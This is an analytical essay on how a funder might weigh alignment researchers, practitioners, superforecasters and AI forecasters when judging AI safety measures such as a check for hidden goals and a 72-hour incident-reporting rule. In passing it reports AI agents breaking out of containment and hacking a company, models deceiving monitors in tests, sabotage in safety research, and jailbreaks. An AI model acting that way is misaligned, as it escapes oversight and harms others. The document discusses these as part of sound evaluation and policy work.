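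People can have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. About 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced AI, although far fewer knew the term for this well. Field's survey measured vocabulary and opinions, and did not test whether anyone could judge a safety measure correctly. A foundation should find out whether machine-learning researchers can follow the argument behind a term, and shouldn't exclude them for being unworried or for not knowing a term that someone could explain in a minute.

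### An early survey of several disciplines

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to have specialists from several disciplines rate the same interventions. Of the 303 people invited, 76 gave complete answers. Twenty-nine of them specialised in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and eight in critical infrastructure.

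The respondents rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, one for each speciality other than AI safety. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. The table shows the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend, with the lowest and highest levels of agreement for each across the four risks.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
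|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62% | 87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Risk committees and similar structures in companies | 59% | 79% |
| Risk limits that halt development or release | 51% | 78% |
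| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51% | 84% |

Respondents' views of filters varied most from risk to risk, and their views of whistleblower protection varied least. They also said that safety drills suit sudden emergencies better than slow harms such as bias.

These are differences between risks, and the study shows much less about differences between disciplines. Uuk and colleagues report strong agreement across the groups on incident reports, outside audits and risk assessments before release. They break down the top-ten choices by discipline only in a coloured chart, which doesn't show what share of each group chose a measure. With only eight infrastructure specialists, the shares would have been unreliable anyway. The specialists also didn't stay within their subjects, since everyone could rate the measures against all four risks. An expert on discrimination might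 judge measures against nuclear risks, which Ballantyne would call trespassing.

Respondents were asked to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. This set aside whether companies would adopt the measure and largely set aside whether they would evade it. For risk assessments before release, respondents were even told that the results would inform the company's decision. They were therefore mainly judging whether a measure would work if everyone carried it out properly.

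The 70–91% agreement on incident reports is therefore weak support for New York's rule. It shows that many experts think reporting would help if developers did it honestly. The measure they rated also included near misses, most of which fall outside New York's definition. Several respondents objected that the measures' effectiveness depended on large "ifs" about implementation. Economists, lawyers and people in industry could have said the most about these. People in industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered.

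These doubts remain despite the high feasibility ratings. At least 91% of respondents accepted each measure as feasible, but the question covered only whether the science and technology were mature enough.

A better survey would ask each reviewer for two estimates, one assuming good enforcement and one assuming the enforcement they expect. Suppose a safety engineer thinks a reporting rule would cut serious incidents by 20% if all developers obeyed it, and an economist expects only a quarter of them to do so. If the effect is proportional to compliance, the estimate falls to 5%. A legislature could then see that noncompliance would remove most of the rule's benefit, and consider stronger penalties.

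Later studies have asked related questions without testing these ratings. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments continued as they were. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, they put only five risks above 10%. Because the experts judged the mitigations as a package, the results don't show which measures they thought would help.

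*Expert Survey* (2025) reduced the problem of specialists judging work outside their fields by having respondents first choose which of 20 categories of research on AI reliability and security matched their expertise. But it then asked whether solving a research problem *and* implementing the solution would reduce severe harm, which again leaves out the difficulty of implementation. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classifies proposed measures but doesn't evaluate their effectiveness or cost.

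### Learning enough to review

An adjacent specialist who wants to judge more than the part they specialize in needs interactional expertise, which takes long immersion in the field's discussions. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, warn against an "interactional expertise lite" that people could claim without independent evidence.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a way to get such evidence. Collins, a sociologist, had spent about a decade in close contact with gravitational-wave physicists. A physicist set eight technical questions, and Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists and several other people answered them. Markers then saw all the answers in random order and scored each from 1 (doesn't know the field) to 4 (knows it), for a maximum total of 32.

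| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins did nearly as well as the specialists and much better than the astronomers and astrophysicists. The best of that group had learned about the subject from seminars, popular articles and papers they read for review committees, which is more exposure than most briefings provide. The social scientists new to the subject could hardly tell the groups apart, so a foundation's staff probably couldn't mark such a test. The evidence is weak because it comes from a handful of people and Collins helped to invent the concept being tested. It also shows only that someone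 can talk like a specialist, and specialists may be wrong about whether a measure works.

A foundation could still adapt the method, for example by having a security engineer spend several weeks with interpretability researchers, reading about failed methods and discussing current ones. The engineer and three working researchers would then answer the same questions in writing, and other researchers would mark the answers without seeing the names. In a field with no shared paradigm, the researchers marking the answers should come from more than one school of thought, or the test may only measure agreement with one school.

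The questions should require reasoning, not just knowledge of definitions. One question about the check might be why a method that finds 19 of 20 planted goals could still miss a goal that nobody planted. One about New York's rule might be whether a developer must report a model that deceives its monitors during a test designed to provoke deception. The law excludes that case, and a good answer would also explain what the state might fail to learn as a result.

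The test should take place shortly before the review, because interactional expertise fades. By the time of the test, Collins had been seeing the physicists much less often. He gave them a mark of 23 and himself 28. He thought their explanation of why engineers might build a detector underground was wrong, but it reflected a change in understanding that he had missed over the previous ten years. AI researchers can change their methods in much less time than that.

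Collins could fill gaps like this with a short conversation, but found it much harder to keep track of whose claims to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that looked respectable to outsiders. None of the physicists Collins asked had read it, because Weber had already lost credibility with them. An outsider reviewing AI safety work needs a partner from the field to explain such judgements, though the partner may also pass on the field's prejudices. The outsider should ask what a discredited researcher got wrong, and be suspicious if the only answer is that nobody respects them.

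## Practitioners who would carry out the intervention

Practitioners are the people who would have to make a safety measure work, unlike alignment researchers and outside specialists, who can recommend one without carrying it out. They include the engineers who would run the check for hidden goals, the staff who would file or read incident reports, the people who decide whether to release a model, and the auditors who would confirm that a company did what it promised. Few people have handled incident reports in AI, so a legislature might also ask people who handle them in other industries.

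### Feasibility and effect

A measure is *feasible* if people can carry it out with an acceptable amount of money and effort. Its *effect* is how much harm falls when they do. Practitioners get regular feedback on feasibility. An engineer who has added a test to a release process knows how many days it took, which teams objected, and what people skipped when the launch date was close. An official who reads incident reports soon learns which details companies leave vague. This knowledge bears on the middle of each claim chain, which concerns whether developers would adopt a measure, evade it or act on its results.

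Practitioners learn much less from experience about whether a measure prevents rare, severe harm. Suppose 1% of releases would cause a serious accident without a safety check and 0.5% would with it. An engineer who runs the check on 50 releases has a 78% chance of seeing no accident. If the check were worthless, the chance would still be 61%. Someone who began with even odds that the check works should therefore be only 56% confident after 50 releases without an accident, though most people would probably feel surer.

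### Whether doing the work helps people predict results

When results are quick and measurable, researchers can test whether experience of a task improves predictions about it. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) used an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, each offering a different motivation, such as a small bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope then showed 208 academics the average scores for three versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

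The academics did well as a group. The average of their forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the actual scores and missed them by 93 points, about 5% of a typical score. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average. Professors and highly cited researchers were no more accurate than their junior colleagues, and having written a paper on a particular kind of motivation didn't help in predicting its effect. The roughly half who had used the same online platform in their own research did no better than the rest.

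DellaVigna and Pope also tested practical experience more directly. They recruited 504 other workers from the platform and randomly assigned about half to do the key-pressing task before forecasting. The rest spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task. Those who had pressed the keys made errors that were 24 points larger on average, although the academics had expected the experience to help noticeably. One explanation is that each worker tried only one version of the task, so they learned how it felt to them but not how other people would respond to the other versions.

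Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, studied people with real campaign experience. They collected 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana, and measured how far each one shifted opinion. The survey experiment had 23,167 participants, some of whom saw no messages and served as a comparison group, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

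The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict the effects. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople expected messages to be more persuasive than they were, but once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue made predictions more accurate.

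Poor feedback may explain much of this, because a campaign learns whether it won but seldom which sentence changed anyone's mind. *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, a blog post by Grow Progress, a company that sells message testing, reports that only 53% of the practitioners said they often used rigorous tests. The task may also have been unusually hard, because professionals had already chosen all 172 messages, which may have differed little.

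Practitioners did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, which compared forecasts about seven messages promoting masks. Practitioners and academics were both more accurate than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed predictions by 640 behavioural scientists and found them no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". A funder could include that rule's predictions alongside its panel's and see which members beat it on the seed questions.

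Practitioners and academics may also make different mistakes. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* found that practitioners identified more of the interventions that worked, while academics identified more of those that didn't. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals would work. A practitioner might back 8 of them along with 45 useless ones, while an academic backs 5 along with 18 useless ones. The practitioner's list is the better starting point if the foundation can afford to test many proposals, but it is a poor list to fund directly, especially if a useless measure could make companies overconfident, as with the check for hidden goals.

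### How far these findings apply to AI

Participants in both main studies predicted effects. They weren't asked how long a measure would take to set up or how people would get around it, so the studies give no reason to distrust an engineer's estimate of the work a check involves. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that experts might have an advantage where institutional details matter or where they have time to run a pilot study, and both conditions could apply to a release check.

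The findings about predicting effects probably apply even more strongly to AI. The campaigners were predicting small changes in opinion that a survey could measure within days, whereas nobody can measure a fall in catastrophic risk. Even short-term technical results are hard to predict. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers often mispredicted the results of AI safety experiments, and those making the predictions included the people running the experiments.

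DellaVigna and Pope did find one good sign of accuracy, a correct answer to another question of the same kind. Forecasters who came close on one version of the task, which paid a bonus of four cents per 100 points, tended to do better on the others. Using this answer together with signs of effort and confidence, they could pick out a group, made up of a fifth of the online workers, whose members were individually nearly as accurate as the academics. A foundation that wants a practitioner's opinion on effects should therefore test the practitioner with seed questions, as it would anyone else.

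### What developers and regulators expected, and what happened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a rare case in which an AI developer set out its expectations for safety measures and later reviewed them. The voluntary policy, which dates from September 2023, requires stricter safeguards as the company's models become more capable. In its review, Anthropic (2026) reports that the next level of safeguards proved feasible at reasonable cost. These safeguards, which the company activated in May 2025, include classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had also expected other companies to adopt similar policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months.

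Anthropic was less successful at predicting what the policy would achieve. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would create agreement about the risk and help persuade governments to act. Instead, it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a large laboratory trial.

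*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by the employee who led the revision, describes what the safeguards required in practice. Staff had to build the classifiers into production systems, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get partners that offered the models on other platforms to run the same protections. Much of this depended on busy people in different departments who had their own views of what was dangerous. An alignment researcher judging the classifiers from a published paper would probably overlook much of this work.

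The same employee is "pretty uncertain" whether the protection was worth the energy it took. On security, the employee says that staff disagreed about whether the company was trying to stop its own sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The employee also worries that concentrating on a few prominent measures led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements. So a person could work on safeguards for more than a year, know in detail how people carried them out, and still not know how much good they did.

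This is one company's assessment of itself. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports Anthropic now publishes under the policy still rely largely on self-reporting.

California's incident-reporting law is a clearer example of a measure that people could carry out but that missed an important event. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. A company could therefore comply fully with the law without reporting such a hack to the state.

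New York's rule could easily have the same gap. As National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes it, California's definition covers much the same kinds of event as New York's, and a shorter deadline doesn't require companies to report an event that neither law covers. An official at the office that receives the reports could have said whether companies were filing on time, but would have needed to look at unreported incidents to discover the problem. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a group of experts advising California's governor recommended expanding incident reporting.

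### Practitioners who would bear the cost

The people who know most about feasibility often work for the companies that would pay for the measure. They may exaggerate the cost of a rule they want to avoid, or call a measure sufficient because their company already has it. Companies also try to influence the rules directly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

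A funder can partly correct for this by asking which answer would suit the employer. Anthropic's report that its safeguards were affordable is fairly credible, because it weakens any developer's case, including Anthropic's own, that such safeguards cost too much. Its view that one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection alone deserves more scrutiny, because Anthropic used it to justify loosening its own commitments. That view has some outside support on security, where Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged the strictest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible".

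Excluding company employees would lose much of this knowledge and wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Auditors earn money from audits, and a regulator may want a larger office. People also change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written by thirteen people for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, advises on how to implement California's law. By the time it appeared, one of the thirteen had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of the paper's advisers had moved to OpenAI.

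CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two California laws that create a framework for outside audits, a public registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In some circumstances, Anthropic's policy also requires outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. But the company still selects them, so a foundation should ask who could have rejected a reviewer and whether they ever have.

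### Asking for facts instead of a verdict

A foundation can use practitioners' knowledge without asking them whether it should fund a measure. *Trust but Verify* describes a similar approach in California, where companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. A panel could ask practitioners for facts and cost estimates, check as many as it can, and have other people judge the harm. It would have to seek practitioners out, since few people in industry answered Uuk and colleagues' survey.

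| Practitioner | About the check for hidden goals | About the 72-hour reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | How many working days did your last examination of a model's internals take? | How long after an alert do you usually know what a model did? |
| Release staff | Which test results delayed a release last year, and for how long? | Who decides that an incident has occurred, and who can overrule them? |
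| Auditors | What access have companies refused you? | Which records would show that a company knew earlier than it said? |
| Regulators | What can you legally demand to see before a release? | How many reports could your staff investigate in a month? |
| Incident-reporting staff in other industries | How often did an accident follow a clean inspection? | Which incidents did you hear about from someone other than the company? |

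Most of these questions concern things that have already happened, which makes a false answer riskier for the person giving it. The panel can ask for documents and put the same question separately to several companies and their former employees. If two companies say the check would delay a release by a week and a third says three months, the panel should ask the third for a list of the steps. That company may have assumed it would need to retrain the model, or the others may have left something out.

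A practitioner's claim that a measure is impossible needs the same treatment, because it often means impossible at the present budget or before the planned launch. The panel should describe one exact version of the measure and ask how much staff time, computing and delay it would require, then ask what the practitioner would drop if they had half as long. The panel may learn more from the second answer about how the measure would work under pressure. An auditor's offer to do the work for a fixed price is better evidence than an estimate, because the auditor loses money if the price is too low.

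The panel should keep practitioners' cost estimates and compare them with what a pilot actually costs. Over several projects, these comparisons can give practitioners a track record in judging feasibility.

Practitioners should also see the panel's description of the measure before anyone estimates its effect, since they may notice that the measure depends on access no company has granted or a decision no employee has the authority to make. If a practitioner also says the measure won't reduce harm, the panel can ask why and turn the reason into a claim that someone else can check. One such claim is "Engineers will run the detector until the model passes," which a security engineer could test on a model with a planted goal.

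## Forecasters

Once a panel has collected facts and costs from practitioners, someone has to turn them into probabilities. Forecasters do this regularly. Unlike most other reviewers, they have a long record of judgements checked against events, although few of those events involved AI.

### The case for generalists with a record

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed completely about where the Cold War was heading. He collected checkable predictions from a wide range of experts and reported in a 2005 book that they had done no better than random guessing, as Harford recounts in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, a newspaper column in Arabic translation. Tetlock then looked for people who could do better, and called them superforecasters.

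The term "superforecaster" has a fairly exact meaning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their advantage lasted several years, so it wasn't just luck. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

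A foundation's staff can check a forecaster's track record without understanding AI, which is why Goldman thought track records were the best evidence a layperson can have. Superforecasters also seldom depend on alignment researchers for grants or esteem. But they usually find out how often similar things have happened and then adjust a little for the present case. That method works for elections and wars, but there is hardly any history to start from when the question is about a model with hidden goals.

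### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. It called this the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because it also wanted to see whether the two groups could change each other's minds.

The institute looked for experts by contacting university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts judged the hundreds of applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 80 they chose, 32 specialised in AI. Among the 14 participants the organisers classed as experts on biological risk, eight were graduate students and one was a professor.

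About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. During the tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who volunteered and stayed may well have been more worried about catastrophe than their colleagues.

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the groups differed most over the long-run threat from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. People who thought AI very dangerous made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm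 their views once they no longer risked an embarrassing score. Some participants give a more mundane explanation, that they had already been forecasting for months when the two groups met and nobody had to take part in the discussion.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

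Individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

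The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each had given to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
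| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were between two and four times as high. One fact, that language models improved faster than expected, explains all four events, so the table is closer to a single observation that favours the experts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the events were independent.

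The experts' readiness to predict change hurt their forecasts about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a wider margin than the superforecasters did. A funder therefore can't conclude that the experts were better at judging new technology in general. They may have understood AI better, or they may expect every technology to advance quickly and have been lucky with AI.

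The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The best forecasters were about as alarmed as the worst, so accuracy on these questions does not help identify whose view of catastrophe to trust.

Estimates of very small risks also depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of human extinction (one in so many) instead of a percentage, their estimates fell about a millionfold. Nobody has tested whether superforecasters show the same effect, though they are more used to thinking in probabilities. A foundation that wants an estimate of catastrophic risk should at least ask for it in both forms.

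### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

The institute's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly since June 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect faster progress. An expert's discipline made little difference to their forecasts.

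Individuals differed far more than groups. The panel asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. If a foundation had consulted a single forecaster, the answer would have depended heavily on which one it chose.

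In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compares forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with what happened. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute gives further examples in two summaries, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

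| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task, measured by how long an expert takes, that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (experts and superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
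| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some of these misses are less dramatic than they look. The programming test had 15 problems, so a score of 33% means the model solved five. And most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

For mathematics, by contrast, Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems the month before, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By then AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.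 In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

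The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late on a question about their own subject. The panel's median expert did better, giving a 60% chance by 2040. But Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Even in the summer of 2026, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

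Researchers disagree about how to interpret this record. Astral Codex Ten reports that some regard it as one large mistake, since AI benchmarks tend to improve together, and expect future forecasts to be better. Others think the usual method fails in AI because past rates of progress are a worse guide than arguments from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it.

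Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030. A foundation still shouldn't let the value of the check for hidden goals depend on a forecast of slow progress. It can ask reviewers whether the check would still work if the models they expect in 2030 arrived next year.

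### Why a conditional forecast is not yet a causal one

Even with an accurate forecast of AI progress or catastrophe, a foundation wouldn't know whether to pay for the check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that decision-makers who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular action would change it. They recommend *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of an outcome if someone takes a given action. The foundation would want one forecast of serious incidents at companies that adopt the check and another for companies that don't.

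Subtracting the incident rate of companies that adopt the check from the rate of those that don't can give a badly wrong estimate of the check's effect. Suppose an industry has 200 companies, half of them careful and half careless. Each year 5% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones have a serious incident. The check is useless and changes neither rate, but 80 of the careful companies adopt it and only 20 of the careless ones do.

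| | Careful companies | Their incidents | Careless companies | Their incidents | Incidents per 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the check | 80 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Did not adopt it | 20 | 1 | 80 | 16 | 17 |

A perfect forecaster would say 8% for companies with the check and 17% for companies without it. The foundation would conclude that a useless check cuts the risk by more than half. Scoring wouldn't expose the mistake, because both forecasts are correct. A forecaster who realised the check was useless and so gave both groups the industry average of 12.5% would score worse.

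The foundation needs a *causal forecast*, an estimate of how the same companies would fare with the check and without it. In the example, it could get one by comparing careful companies only with other careful companies, and careless companies only with other careless ones. The apparent benefit would then disappear. But real companies differ in many more ways. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would divide them into 1,024 groups, too many for a person to forecast separately. The list might also omit the characteristic that matters.

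A simpler approach is to ask forecasters to assume that a lottery decides which companies adopt the check. Careful companies are then no more likely to have it than careless ones, so the difference between a forecaster's predictions for companies with and without the check is their estimate of its effect. If the foundation can persuade companies to hold such a lottery for a pilot, it can also score the forecasts. Without a lottery, nobody sees how the companies that adopted the check would have done without it.

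Conditional forecasts also help people work out which facts are worth waiting for. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to generate 75 questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk. If a reviewer says that no possible answer would change their view of the check, that helps the foundation decide how to treat the view.

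### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional forecasts to evaluate safety measures. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, and asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The researchers then asked for the same probability in 13 scenarios about what large language models could do, and in further scenarios with safeguards. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median forecasts.

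| Scenario | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their best models private and protect the models against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Governments of major economies would require companies that make genetic material to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request. The experts thought these measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

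This is closer to a causal estimate than the forecasts in the 200-company example, because the experts compared worlds with equally capable AI. But like the respondents to Uuk and colleagues' survey, they had to assume that companies and governments would adopt the measures. The combined figure is also little help to a foundation that can pay for only one of the measures.

Researchers have since checked some of the forecasts in this area. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

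In a later trial, forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated how much language models would help. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Before the results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to finish all three tasks. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% did, so the models made no detectable difference.

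The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Perhaps people who have done something for years forget how hard it is to learn. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance, but DellaVigna and Pope also found that doing a task didn't help people predict how others would perform.

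Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a person doing laboratory work. The same people could easily be too pessimistic about one claim in a chain and too optimistic about the next, so it helps to score each claim separately.

Nobody has checked the estimates of the epidemic risk itself, and 2028 won't settle them. A year without an epidemic is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%:

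0.997 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 1.012

At that rate, it would take about 57 quiet years for the credibility of the lower figure relative to the higher one to double.

A later survey gives some reason to doubt the conditional estimates. The experts had said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI then did match them, yet the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later, before they saw the trial's results, put the risk of a similar outbreak at 0.3%. Inconsistency may explain only part of the gap, since the later forecasters were a different sample, the wording had changed, and some may not have known about o3. But a funder should ask forecasters again once a condition comes true, because they may not stand by their earlier estimates.

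### AI forecasters

Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten. An AI forecaster, usually a commercial language model inside a program that guides it through research, can answer in minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test on a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. A system from the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance that American infection rates would halve by 2040. It based this estimate on a list of requirements that all had to be met, including a vaccine or treatment against more than 200 viruses, money for trials and public willingness to use the result. A foundation could get a claim chain like this one for the check for hidden goals on the day the application arrived.

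On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Harford gives slightly later scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the public. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

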